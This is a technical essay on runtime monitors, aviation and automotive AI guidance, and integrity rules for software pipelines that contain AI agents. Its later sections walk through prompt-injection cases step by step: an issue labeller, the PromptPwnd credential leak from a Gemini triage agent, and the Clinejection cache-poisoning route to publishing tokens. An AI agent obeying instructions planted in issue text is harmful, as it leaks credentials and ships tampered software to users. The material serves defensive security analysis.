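| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
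| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex, with lane information | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Lane information clearly reduced needless braking. But the researchers assumed that lane detection was always correct, so no run included the double failure that distinguishes the two designs. They tested the other link, from safety layer to network, in a different simulator because TransFuser++ cannot accept constraints. In that simulator, the planner steered around the missed obstacle and finished the route in 29 of 39 runs. No system has yet used both links.

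### Too many fallbacks

Perception Simplex finished one route in ten in the second test, a completion rate few car buyers would accept. An overcautious monitor can also reduce safety, because an unexpected stop on a motorway is dangerous and operators may switch off a system that keeps interrupting them. A software agent has an advantage because its proposed changes to a company's servers can usually wait for someone to review them, whereas a car travelling at 20 m/s must act at once.

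Engineers can reduce fallbacks by estimating the recoverable states more accurately, responding in stages as the rover does, or looking further ahead. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) provides evidence for looking ahead. In the study, a simulated car had to pass checkpoints and stay out of restricted areas within a fixed budget. The researchers injected faulty commands that were safe at the time but would make the mission fail, and they tested each method in 108 runs.

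| Monitor | Mission faults detected | Missions completed | Fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 44% | 0 |
| Simplex, for collisions and similar dangers | 0% | 44% | 1.4 |
| Present state of the mission only | 41% | 44% | 30.3 |
| Predicted driving safety and mission | 59% | 73% | 5.4 |

The monitor that checked only the present state intervened most often but did not reduce the number of missions lost compared with having no monitor, because it usually acted too late to save them. Predicting a command's consequences gave better results with far fewer interventions.

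The zero for Simplex is unsurprising, since that monitor had no information about checkpoints or restricted areas. A runtime monitor enforces only the properties that someone has written into it, so a car whose monitor prevents collisions may still drive to the wrong place.

### Shared sensors

A monitor that relies on the same sensors as the learned controller can fail along with it. The rover's network and monitor both get distances from the same lidar. If the beam passes through a glass door, both will treat the path as clear, and partitioning between the virtual machines will not prevent the error. Bansal and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that no sensor fails.

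The rover's designers kept the camera out of the safety functions because distances estimated from images are less accurate and depend on the lighting. That removes one source of error from the monitor, but the monitor would still need a different kind of sensor, such as radar, to check the lidar's readings.

### Tasks with no simple alternative

Simplex requires a fallback that engineers can verify, and for many uses of neural networks there isn't one. For example, engineers use a network to recognise pedestrians because nobody knows how to write rules that do the job.

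A car can avoid hitting an object without identifying it, so the lidar algorithm in Perception Simplex checks only whether something is there. Its guarantee covers stationary obstacles and those moving away, which leave the car more room to stop, but not a pedestrian who steps into the road. The approach also fails when the meaning of an object matters, as with a traffic light, because distance measurements cannot show whether the light is red.

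*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda, proposes that networks turn what they perceive into an explicit description of objects, positions and relationships, which conventional software can then check. The description should include uncertainty and allow the answer "unknown", so that later software can slow or stop the system. The proposal also places a Simplex layer with a verified controller beneath these components. An explicit description makes contradictions easier to find, but a consistent description can still be wrong. If the network reports a red light as green with high confidence, a checker needs another source of information to detect the error.

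For such tasks, the practical choices are to add that source, restrict where the system may operate, or verify the network itself as well as possible. Aviation regulators have put most of their effort into verifying the network.

### Aviation and road guidance in late 2026

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The rules respond to the EU's AI Act and set general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had still not responded to them in September. EASA plans a second proposal to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

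Meanwhile, companies work from EASA's concept papers. The main requirement is learning assurance, which is evidence that the developers have found and corrected errors in the training process and that the network performs well on new data. Architecture supplements this evidence. EASA's framework includes a separate part on mitigating safety risks. In Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*, Guillaume Soudain of EASA says this part anticipates cases where developers struggle to meet the requirements for learning assurance or explainability.

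Under Issue 02 of the concept paper, from March 2024, adding a monitor does not make a learned component eligible for the most critical functions. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will initially accept only applications whose learned components contain nothing at Level A or B. It also does not lower a learned component's level merely because the component is part of a larger system. A company that adds a monitor to a network would therefore need a more specific argument for developing the network less rigorously. EASA is exploring runtime monitors as one acceptable way to meet its objectives.

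Issue 03, which EASA proposed on 3 June 2026, extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to advanced automation. EASA (2026) says that in such operations the human user may be remote or absent. An automatic fallback is then more important, because there may be nobody there to take over.

In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) proposes that an AI tool that an aviation organisation uses in its work may not need qualification if an independent check fully verifies its output. If people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without such a check, the tool should be qualified in proportion to the risk. This is the closest that aviation guidance comes to addressing an agent in a pipeline, where much depends on whether anything checks the agent's work before a trusted step uses it.

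The FAA has proceeded case by case, starting with functions that can do little harm. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small Level D neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. The safeguard is the pilot, who decides whether to follow the advice. EASA warns that a human "in the loop" also needs training, suitable alerts and a workable way to override the system.

Both authorities are waiting for an industry standard on developing airborne machine learning, which SAE International calls ARP6983 and its European counterpart EUROCAE calls ED-324. The draft went out for comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). Slides from the same month give a publication target of June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). That date has since slipped to 31 December 2026, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the document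 as a draft, so its treatment of monitors and fallbacks could change.

EASA's aviation guidance treats additional safety measures as a way to handle the risk that remains after learning assurance. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company MSBAI, therefore overstates the case for aviation when it says that nuclear, aviation and national-security guidance "now requires this pattern" of learned components behind independent checks. The paper also acknowledges that its sources include concept papers, roadmaps and an unfinished standard.

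For road vehicles, the corresponding document is ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and artificial intelligence, which ISO published in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before there is enough agreement for a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 covers architectural measures as well as data, testing and monitoring in operation, so carmakers can include a Simplex design in their safety case. They still have to show that the monitor and the fallback are adequate for their particular vehicle.

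## Grading pipeline steps and deciding which way data may flow

To apply EASA's distinction between checked and unchecked AI output to a software pipeline, engineers first need to know how much harm each step could do and which other steps use its output. Computer security has had a theory of which of those uses are safe since the 1970s.

### A graded release pipeline

Suppose a company publishes an open-source program, which customers download or use on the company's servers. Anyone can report a bug. One agent sorts (triages) the reports, and another writes a patch, a proposed change to the code. Deterministic steps then test, build, sign and deploy the program.

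The company can grade each step by the worst result its failure could have and by how soon and reliably others would notice the failure. Noticing matters because a mistake that someone reverses within minutes does less harm. Controllability matters in ISO 26262 for the same reason.

| Step | Worst result | Who would notice | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage (agent) | An urgent report waits under the wrong label | The person who sent it, within days | Low |
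| Patch (agent) | The new code contains a hidden weakness | A reviewer or a test might, but not reliably | Low if a separate step checks it, otherwise high |
| Tests | Faulty code passes | Perhaps nobody until customers suffer | High |
| Build | The finished program contains code that is not in the source | Almost nobody, because reviewers read the source | High |
| Signing | An attacker's program gets a valid signature | Almost nobody, because customers' computers accept it | High |
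| Deployment | The wrong version reaches every server | Operators, within minutes, and they can restore the old version | Medium |

Rushby notes that malfunction or unintended function is often more serious than loss of function. If the signing step stops working, the release is late, but if it signs the wrong file, customers install that file. Deployment would also be graded high if a bad version could delete customers' data, because restoring the old program would not bring the data back.

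The patch has two possible grades because its effect depends on whether it is checked before the build uses it. Without a check, the agent would need the same assurance as the build, and nobody knows how to provide that for a language model. If a reliable check comes first, the worst result of a bad patch is that the check rejects it.

### Biba's integrity rules

Kenneth Biba set out rules for safe data flow in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a study for the US Air Force. Each piece of data has an integrity level based on the damage that sabotaging it could cause. Each program has a level based mainly on how much its user can be trusted. Integrity is separate from secrecy. In Biba's example, many unimportant programs may read a database of transport routes, but few should be able to change it, because military logistics would depend on it in an emergency.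 Open-source code also needs protection from tampering, even though anyone may read it.

Let i(x) be the integrity level of x. Biba's strict policy has three rules:

- **No reading down:** program s may read data d only if i(d) ≥ i(s).
- **No writing up:** s may change d only if i(d) ≤ i(s).
- **No calling up:** s may start another program t only if i(t) ≤ i(s).

The first two rules ensure that data never reaches a higher level, however many programs handle it. If program s reads d₁ and writes d₂, then i(d₂) ≤ i(s) ≤ i(d₁), and the same applies to each later program in the chain.

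In the release pipeline, the deployment step may read the signed program, and the triage agent may read error logs from deployment. Neither agent may edit the tests or start the signing step. But the rules also stop the high-integrity build step from reading the agent's low-integrity patch. The test step has the same problem, because running a file counts as reading it under Biba. Under the strict policy, the company could never release code that an agent wrote.

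### When a program reads low-integrity data

Biba also described looser policies. Under one of these, the ring policy, a program may read anything, and only the rules on writing and starting programs apply. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, this policy relies on programs to process their inputs correctly. That is reasonable for a well-tested compiler, which ignores comments in the source code regardless of their content.

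It is unreasonable to expect a language model to separate commands from data in its input. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore et al., 2026) compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form. Programmers solved SQL injection by fixing the structure of the query before inserting the user's text. This works because SQL has a grammar that separates commands from data, but natural language has no such grammar.

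The low-water-mark policy also lets a program read anything, but reading can lower the program's own level. After program s reads data d, the program's new level is min(i(s), i(d)). An agent that starts at medium and opens a stranger's bug report drops to low, and from then on it can't change medium or high data. MITRE's study calls this behaviour "rather disagreeable", because a program can lose access to files it needs and recover only by starting again. For an agent, starting again means a new session that contains none of the old text.

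Anything the agent saves must also be marked low, or a later session would trust it. *ClawMMU* (2026), a design for agent memory, gives derived data the lowest level among its inputs and lets only the owner raise it. *Kairos* (2026), a monitor for agents' actions, applies a similar rule to every location an agent writes, and never adds the agent's own output to its set of trusted values. These rules are crude, since one untrusted sentence can lower the level of everything the agent saves afterwards. A finer rule would have to track individual values through a language model, which *Kairos* describes as an open problem.

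GitHub, which hosts software projects, already enforces a rule against reading down. GitHub's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes five levels for project content:

| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| Merged | Changes already in the main version of the code |
| Approved | Items from the project's owners, members and collaborators |
| Unapproved | Items from outside contributors |
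| None | Items from people with no history in the project |
| Blocked | Items from users the project has banned |

The person who sets up an agent chooses a minimum level, and a filter removes everything below that level before it reaches the agent. GitHub suggests "merged" for agents that review code and "unapproved" for triage. The triage setting would filter out reports written by customers with no history in the project, who may be the majority. To include those reports, the company would have to choose "none" and treat everything the agent produces as low.

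The labels can also be wrong. According to GitHub's documentation, every item in a private project counts as approved. If a support tool copied a customer's email into a private project, any attacker's text in it would count as approved.

### Raising the integrity of a patch

To use the agent's patch, the company needs a controlled exception to Biba's rules. David Clark and David Wilson proposed a suitable model, based on commercial practice, in which people can change important data only through certified procedures called well-formed transactions. A certified procedure may take unverified data as input, but must either make it valid or reject it. Clark and Wilson also emphasised separation of duties. In Rushby's example, the person who authorises a purchase should not also select the vendor.

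Security researchers call raising an integrity label endorsement. In the release pipeline, a review step would endorse the patch before any high-grade step uses it. The review has to establish four things:

- The patch has a stated property that is enough for its next use. A check that a patch changes only the user manual may justify publishing the manual, but says nothing about a change to the login code.
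- The approval applies to one exact version. Otherwise the agent could alter the patch afterwards.
- Low-integrity data did not cause the approval. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) calls this non-malleability, meaning that an attacker who controls only low-integrity data cannot trigger the upgrade. A patch that deletes the test it would fail violates this condition, and so does a bug report that talks a reviewing model into approving.
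- The approver is independent of the author. For agent memory, the same paper requires at least two independent parties, who use separate authenticated channels or belong to separate administrative domains. Two copies of one model reading the same bug report would not qualify, because the same sentence could mislead both.

The review step itself needs the high grade, like the partitioning software on an aircraft.

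On GitHub, a project's maintainers can endorse a bug report by attaching a label. Projects can also switch on endorsement by emoji, by default a thumbs-up or a heart. An emoji is convenient but weak evidence of approval, since a maintainer may add a heart only to thank someone. A mistaken endorsement matters less for a report than for a patch, because it only lets an agent read the report. GitHub also acknowledges that if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, the filter will still treat the attacker's comments as approved.

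Endorsement should not change secrecy rules. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal language for describing agents, includes an "endorse" operation that relaxes noninterference for integrity but preserves it for confidentiality. In such a system, approving a patch does not give the agent permission to publish a password it has read.

### Noninterference with permitted exceptions

Biba's rules control access only to the data and programs that someone has labelled, so data can bypass them through an overlooked folder. Noninterference can reveal such a gap because it concerns the build's output. Its basic form compares a run of the pipeline with the same run with all the agent's actions removed. The agent does not interfere with the build if, for every possible run, removing those actions leaves the output unchanged. Any agent that contributes code fails this test, since its patches are supposed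 to change the output.

Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, analyses a version of noninterference that allows exceptions. He builds on work by Haigh and Young but argues that one of their theorems is wrong. In the release pipeline, the agent may affect the build only through the review. The comparison then deletes only those agent actions that no review action follows.

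For example, suppose the agent submits a patch, a reviewer approves it, and the agent then writes a file into a folder that the build uses. The comparison keeps the patch but deletes the later file. If this changes the finished program, the agent can bypass the review.

Strict noninterference is also too strong for avionics functions that communicate. Di Vito (1998), in *A Formal Model of Partitioning for Integrated Modular Avionics*, a report for NASA, therefore uses the same benchmark as Rushby's Gold Standard, an equivalent set of separate computers. For every application a, the model requires

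only_a(run(C)) = run(only_a(C))

where C is the list of all commands, "run" produces the list of their results, and "only_a" keeps the entries that belong to a. In words, each application must get the same results on the shared computer as it would if its commands ran alone.

Di Vito illustrates a violation with two applications. The first reads 7 from a sensor, adds 1 and sends 8 to an actuator. The second reads 12 and sends 13. By mistake, both store their results in the same memory location. If the first finishes before the second starts, both outputs are correct. But if the second runs just after the first has done its addition, the first sends 13, which it could never have done if it ran on its own computer.

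A pipeline would have the same flaw if the build and an agent's job both saved app.zip to the same folder. The signing step would sign the agent's file only when the agent's job finished after the build but before the signing, so most test runs would look normal.

Di Vito used a theorem prover to show that three designs meet the requirement for every list of commands that obeys their access rules. The simplest design has a fixed set of applications, permanently assigns each resource to at most one of them, and allows no communication between applications. The other two add shared resources and messages. The model covers memory but not timing.

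### Where pipelines differ from aircraft

Avionics partitioning mainly guards against design faults, but a pipeline also faces attackers. Rushby considers it implausible that a fault would make one aircraft partition send secret signals to another, for example by creating files with agreed names, because the sender and receiver would have to collude. In a pipeline, one attacker's text could reach both the triage agent and the patch agent and tell them to collude.

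Arguments that assume random errors also fail against attackers. A checksum catches most scrambled messages, but an attacker who knows the formula can compute a valid checksum for every false message. Pipelines therefore need cryptographic signatures. GitHub's *Under the hood*, which describes the security design of its agent workflows, assumes that an agent will try to use unintended channels and abuse legitimate ones. A small, highly assured separating mechanism and a ban on undeclared connections are still useful against attackers.

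The second difference is how often the system changes. An aircraft's configuration stays fixed between approvals, but a software company may change its code, libraries and AI models every day, so it cannot retest the whole system each time as thoroughly as an aircraft maker would. It can still use the principle behind DO-297, that a change inside one partition need not invalidate the evidence for the others. If the safety argument depends on the boundary around the agent, the company can replace the model without redoing the whole argument. However, a more capable model may get through gaps in the boundary that the old one did not.

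A change to the boundary itself must be verified again. The file that defines the pipeline has the same function as the integrator's configuration table, so it needs the high grade and the agents must not be able to edit it. In GitHub's system, which follows this pattern, the compiler defines each workflow stage's permissions, the data that stage may produce and the later stages that may use that data.

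The third difference is that some of the pipeline's data is harder to check. Many avionics messages are numbers with known units and ranges, so a receiver can reject an impossible airspeed. The triage agent's output can be almost as simple. If the agent has to pick one of five labels, an attacker who controls it can cause a wrong choice but cannot pass an instruction to the next step. A range check cannot detect a harmful patch, however. Nor can integrity labels, which record where data came from and who approved it, because an approved patch may still be wrong. Narrow, declared channels can ensure that every patch goes through review, but a reviewer still has to judge what the patch does.

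### Were pipelines ever deterministic?

One objection is that real pipelines were never deterministic, so there is nothing for these rules to protect. Pipelines contain flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code, and unpinned dependencies, which are libraries that the build downloads in their newest version. The same source code can therefore produce different programs on different days, even with no agent involved.

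Separation does not require perfect determinism. Rushby asks that a partition's behaviour across an interruption be predictable "without reference to anything external to the partition". A test that fails at random because of its own internal timing does not violate separation, but one that fails because an agent filled the disk does. Trust does not require perfection either. MITRE's study defines integrity as adherence to a defined code of behaviour and says that this implies no guarantee about absolute behaviour.

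The objection is stronger as a practical warning. If a test often fails at random, nobody can easily tell when an agent caused the failure. Comparing builds with and without the agent's actions also reveals little if two builds of the same source differ. Rerunning failed tests lets more bugs through. If a flaky test misses a bug in 10% of runs, and the team accepts a patch that passes any one of three independent runs, the bug gets through with probability 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

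Unpinned dependencies break Biba's rules whether or not the company uses agents, because a high-grade build step reads whatever library version an outsider has just published. The company can fix this by listing the exact version and cryptographic hash of every library and reviewing changes to that list as carefully as it reviews patches.

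## Finding the channels from an agent to trusted steps

Integrity rules do not cover connections that nobody has noticed, such as a library cache shared by an agent's job and the build. Makers of multicore avionics have to list interference channels before they can limit them. A team that adds an agent to a pipeline similarly needs to list the channels through which the agent could affect each trusted step.

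### Listing what an agent shares with a trusted step

The team can work from both ends:

1. Write down every trusted step in the project, including steps in workflows that never call the agent.
2. Write down everything the agent could change or use up. The job's permissions and tools determine this, whatever the prompt says. An agent whose prompt mentions only labels can still delete files if it can run commands.
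3. For each trusted step, write down everything that could affect its result, such as source code, libraries, installed tools, settings, passwords, disk space and time.
4. Mark every item that appears on both lists.
5. Follow indirect routes. If the agent can affect some other step, add everything that step can change to the agent's list, and repeat until the list stops growing.
6. For each marked item, record what kind of interference it could carry, who can start the agent, and whether the connection is intended.

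Let W(a) be the set of things agent a can change or use up, and D(s) the set of things step s depends on. Every item in W(a) ∩ D(s) is a possible channel. Under the fifth instruction, the team adds W(t), the set of things step t can change or use up, to W(a) for every step t where W(a) ∩ D(t) is not empty. This lists too much, because some steps check their input, but the team can stop following a route where it reaches a check they have verified.

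To fill in the lists, the team has to understand the platform as well as the workflow's own file. On GitHub, for example, a workflow can read and write the project's cache even if its file never mentions caching.

### Ten channels

An agent can interfere with a trusted step in three ways. It can change data the step uses, affect the step's timing, or gain authority, meaning a permission that only the step should have. Spatial partitioning covers data and authority, and temporal partitioning covers timing.

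| Channel | Interference | Nearest counterpart in an aircraft or car |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace files | Data | Memory that two partitions can both write |
| Build cache | Data and timing | Shared processor cache, for timing only |
| Artifacts | Data | Message through a declared port |
| Environment variables and credentials | Authority and data | Supervisor mode |
| Step outputs | Data | Speed value sent from one component to another |
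| Agent instruction files | Data and authority | Configuration data that a component loads |
| Pipeline definitions | Authority | The integrator's configuration table |
| Network | Data and authority | None, because partitions have only declared connections |
| Compute quotas and time | Timing | Time slots and memory bandwidth |
| Reviewers' attention | Timing, then data | A pilot's attention to recommendations and alerts |

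**Files.** The workspace is the folder on the runner that holds a job's files. If the agent and the tests run in the same job, the agent can alter a test or an installed tool before the test step uses it. By default nothing prevents this, because GitHub explains that everything in a job runs in one trust domain. A workspace may also contain outsiders' code. In June 2026, GitHub (2026) changed the standard step that copies code into the workspace so that it refuses such code in the most commonly abused type of privileged workflow. The change does not cover workflows that start when someone comments on an issue, or scripts that download the code themselves.

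A build cache keeps downloaded libraries so that later runs start faster. An agent that fills it can push out other jobs' entries. In a processor cache this would only slow things down, but in a pipeline someone can then replace the missing entries with different files. GitHub's *Dependency caching* therefore advises treating restored files as untrusted input. Artifacts are files that one job saves for another, such as a compiled program. They are easier to find than cache entries because the workflow declares them, but their contents can still be bad.

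**Credentials and outputs.** Environment variables are named values that a job makes available to its programs, and they often include passwords and access tokens. An agent that can run commands can search for these and publish them in a comment. Hiding the variables may not be enough, because *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) found that GitHub's standard checkout step also writes the job's access token into a settings file in the workspace. A stolen token is worse in one respect than a program in supervisor mode, because the thief can use it from any computer until someone revokes it. An agent can also pass data to a later step through environment variables, for example by changing the folder where that step looks for its tools.

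Step outputs are short pieces of text, such as a version number or a list of labels, that one step passes to later ones. Unlike a speed measurement, an agent's answer can be any text.

**Instructions and definitions.** Many agents load an instruction file from the project before they start work. If the file comes from an outsider's unapproved change, the agent may treat its text as the operator's instructions. The pipeline definition has even more influence because it sets which steps run and with what permissions. It also refers to actions, ready-made steps that other people publish. Anyone who can change one of those actions can change the pipeline without editing its definition.

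**Network.** An agent with open internet access can fetch a page that contains an injected instruction and send secrets out. A firewall can limit the agent to approved addresses, but a program could still send information covertly, for example through the timing of permitted requests. GitHub's *Security Architecture* treats such covert channels as out of scope. This gap matters more for secrecy than for integrity, because a covert signal has no effect on a build step that isn't designed to read it.

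**Time and attention.** Pipeline services limit how many jobs run at once and how many requests each project can make. An agent stuck in a loop can use up the allowance and delay the release. Delay usually does little harm in a pipeline, but it can be harmful if the release contains an urgent security fix or if a script counts a timed-out security scan as a pass.

Reviewers' time is a shared resource as well. GitHub warns that an injected agent could flood a project with pointless issues and proposed changes. A reviewer with five hours a day can spend half an hour on each of ten patches but only three minutes on each of a hundred, so a harmful one is more likely to get through.

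### An issue labeller with two flaws

Step outputs are a common way for outsiders to influence trusted steps. In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied workflows that put outsiders' text into a prompt. They call it Agentic Workflow Injection when that text can influence what the agent or a later step does with the workflow's permissions.

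Their main example comes from the public project for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In simplified form, the workflow labels new issues (bug reports and requests) as follows:

1. Someone opens an issue, which starts the workflow.
2. One job puts the issue's title and text into a prompt that asks Codex to choose labels. A setting allows any GitHub user to trigger this.
3. The job saves Codex's final message as an output called "labels".
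4. Another job extracts each label from that output and runs a command that adds it to the issue.

In a prompt-to-agent flow, the agent follows the stranger's text and misuses its own tools. That could happen here in the job that runs Codex. The usual precaution is to remove tools the agent does not need.

In a prompt-to-script flow, a stranger's text influences the agent's answer, and an ordinary script acts on that answer. Even if Codex had no tools, a stranger could write an issue that led it to name a label of the stranger's choice, and the last job would apply that label using its own permission to edit issues. The agent needs no special access because the script treats the agent's answer as trusted data.

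A wrong label does little harm by itself, but some projects start a sensitive workflow only after a maintainer adds a particular label. A labeller that could add that label would let a stranger start the workflow. OpenAI acknowledged the report.

### Following data through a model

Taint analysis looks for such flows without running the program. It marks data from untrusted sources as tainted and follows it wherever the program copies it. The usual method can't follow data through a language model, because the model's answer need not contain any words from the prompt.

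Wang and colleagues built a tool, TaintAWI, that gets past this point by assuming the worst. If any part of a prompt is tainted, it treats everything the model returns from that call as tainted too. For an action A, let Prompt(A) be the inputs that form the prompt and Output(A) the outputs that the model writes. The tool applies five rules:

- **Source:** a field that an outsider controls is tainted.
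- **Copying:** if u is tainted and data flows from u to v, then v is tainted.
- **Prompt-to-agent:** if u is tainted, u is in Prompt(A), and A gives the model tools, report a flaw.
- **Model:** if u is tainted and in Prompt(A), then everything in Output(A) is tainted.
- **Prompt-to-script:** if a tainted item in Output(A) flows into a command that can change something, report a flaw.

In the issue labeller, the issue's title and text are taint sources. They flow into the prompt of an action with tools, so the analysis tool reports a prompt-to-agent flaw. The model rule then marks Codex's final message as tainted. The taint passes through the job's output, an environment variable in the next job and a script variable to the command that edits the issue, where the analysis tool reports a prompt-to-script flaw.

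The model rule applies the low-water-mark policy to a single call. It is crude, but the tool depends on it. When Wang and colleagues turned the rule off, the tool found only 103 of the 496 flaws they had confirmed, and none of the prompt-to-script flaws.

The tool also looks for guards, such as a rule that only approved users can start the agent, and drops any path that a guard blocks. A sentence in the prompt telling the model to ignore injected instructions does not count as a guard, because nothing separates it from the attacker's text.

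To apply the rules, the tool needs a list of which inputs of each action are prompts and which outputs come from a model. The researchers used a language model to extract this information from the actions' documentation and settings, and they checked the most widely used actions by hand. In a random sample of 100 actions, the model's answers matched those of human reviewers on 95.9% of the fields.

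### What the scan found

Wang and colleagues ran TaintAWI on 13,392 workflows from 10,792 projects. The analysis took about 12 minutes.

| Result | Workflows |
|---|---|
| Contain a path from outsiders' text to an agent or a sensitive command | 881 |
| Path blocked by a guard | 362 |
| Reported as vulnerable | 519 |
| Confirmed by manual review | 496 |
| Confirmed and previously unknown | 343 |

Other people had already reported the remaining 153 confirmed flaws, but the projects had not fixed them.

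Prompt-to-script flows appeared in 419 of the confirmed cases and prompt-to-agent flows in 103, with 26 cases containing both. Most cases therefore involved scripts that used a model's answer, rather than agents with powerful tools. GitHub's ai-inference action, which the researchers class as a plain call to a model rather than an agent, accounted for 393 cases, about half of the 795 workflows they found using it. Anthropic's Claude Code action does give the model tools, but only 13 of the 5,212 workflows that used it were confirmed cases.

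Defaults probably explain much of this difference. Anthropic's action normally runs only for people with permission to change the project, whereas ai-inference has no such check. Of the 881 workflows with a dangerous path, 335 had an effective guard built into the action and only 56 had one added by the workflow's author. Of the 1,033 actions the researchers examined, just 21 offered explicit control over who could start them. Some 301 of those actions did not use a language model, but even if all 21 were among the other 732, they would make up less than 3%.

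Copying also spread the flaws. One of GitHub's official starter workflows asked a model to summarise each new issue and then inserted the summary into a command. GitHub's software inserted the text before the command interpreter read the line, so a quotation mark in the summary could be enough to end the text early and make the rest run as a command. GitHub corrected the template in late February 2026, but 93 of the 519 reported workflows still contained the old version.

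An official Google example had a narrower flaw. Its script checked that the labels were valid but not that the issue number belonged to the batch the agent had received, so one malicious issue could change the labels on another. Google fixed the example after the researchers reported the flaw.

The researchers prioritized 187 of the unknown flaws, in projects that seemed to be in use. They formally reported 85 of these. The other 102 were in projects that had no private way to receive a report. By the time the paper came out, the researchers had received 26 responses, and maintainers had accepted or fixed the flaw in 24 cases.

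### False positives, missed cases and limits

Of the 519 reports, 23 were false alarms, which gives a precision of 95.6%. "Confirmed" here means that the researchers reviewed the workflow and judged it exploitable under their assumptions, not that they attacked each project. An attack that looks possible in review may still fail because the model does not follow the injected instruction, a password is missing, or the workflow is broken.

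The number of flaws TaintAWI missed is harder to estimate because nobody has a complete list. Wang and colleagues ran four other tools on the same workflows and sampled 400 alerts that TaintAWI had not raised. Thirteen were real flaws. The four tools raised thousands of such alerts, so if about 3% are real, TaintAWI could have missed dozens of vulnerable workflows, possibly more than a hundred.

The same comparison may make TaintAWI look better than it is. The other tools found between 66 and 78 of the 496 confirmed flaws, but TaintAWI had supplied that list, so it could not miss any of them. The other tools also don't follow data through a model's answer. It is fairer to conclude that tools miss the prompt-to-script flows, which account for most of the flaws, if they stop tracking data at the prompt.

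TaintAWI only partly analyses common scripts and may not cover new actions. It also detects only the connections that a workflow declares. Wang and colleagues suggest giving the agent just the issue's number and letting it fetch the text with a restricted command. This keeps the text out of the maintainer's instructions, but the model still reads it. The workflow file would then show no path from the issue to the prompt, so a tool like TaintAWI might report no problem. In tests at the security company Aikido, injection often succeeded even when Claude had fetched the text itself.

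### PromptPwnd

Those tests were part of an earlier investigation, which Rein Daelman of Aikido describes in *PromptPwnd*. The clearest case is a prompt-to-agent flow in Google's project for Gemini CLI, a coding agent. The project used Gemini to sort new issues, and its workflow put each issue's text into the prompt. The agent's job held a Gemini key, a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token that could edit issues. The agent could run only a few commands, including one that edited an issue.

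Daelman made a private copy of the project, replaced the real credentials with test ones, and opened an issue containing hidden instructions. The agent followed them and wrote the credentials into the text of the issue. In the public project, anyone could have read them there. The workflow passed the issue text through environment variables, a standard defence that stops a command interpreter from running it, but this gave no protection because the text still reached the model.

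The credentials leaked through the one thing the agent was supposed to edit, so a short list of permitted commands was not enough while the agent could also read secrets. Google fixed the workflow within four days of Aikido's report. Daelman says the same pattern affected at least five Fortune 500 companies but does not name them, and Aikido sells a product that detects this pattern.

### Clinejection

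Cline, an open-source coding agent, had a channel that its workflow files did not show. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a Claude agent to sort new issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the Claude agent by opening an issue, and the agent could run commands. Its GitHub token could read the code and edit issues but not change the code, so the workflow looked fairly harmless.

The security researcher Adnan Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, showed how an attacker could get from there to the job that published Cline's nightly test version:

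1. The attacker opens an issue with instructions in its title.
2. The agent follows them and runs the attacker's program on the runner.
3. The program fills the project's cache past its limit of 10 GB, and GitHub deletes the older entries.
4. The program saves altered libraries under the names that the nightly job will look for.
5. The nightly job restores those libraries and runs the attacker's code.
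6. The code copies the tokens that the job uses to publish Cline.

The attack depended on the cache's storage limit. Nobody can overwrite an existing cache entry, and the agent's token could not delete one. Until November 2025, GitHub removed excess entries only once a day. It then began removing them immediately, so an attacker could empty and refill the cache within minutes. By filling the shared cache, the agent could therefore change another job's data.

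The last weak point was that Cline's tokens for nightly releases could also publish production versions, even though the two had separate jobs. Two of the three marketplaces tie a token to the publisher rather than to one product, and on the third, npm, Cline used the same package for nightly and production releases.

Khan tested the injection on a copy of the project and reported the flaw on 1 January 2026. After several messages went unanswered, he published it on 9 February. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the company removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. It deleted the wrong npm token, so the exposed one remained valid.

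On 17 February, someone used that token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. For the next eight hours, installing the tool also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent. Cline's own program was unchanged, and the company describes OpenClaw as legitimate software. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), a copy of the official advisory, says that Cline then revoked the token and changed how it publishes to npm. Cline also told Khan that it had been unacceptably slow to respond to his report.

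The attacker probably used the route that Khan described, but the public evidence is incomplete. Khan found signs of cache tampering in nightly runs between 31 January and 3 February, before he published anything. He could not confirm how the tampering began. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the attack to an issue whose title contained an injected instruction. The theft almost certainly happened before 9 February, when Cline removed the workflows.

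A list of what the sorting agent could change and a list of what the nightly job depended on would both have included the cache. Cline has since removed caching from the jobs that hold its publishing credentials.

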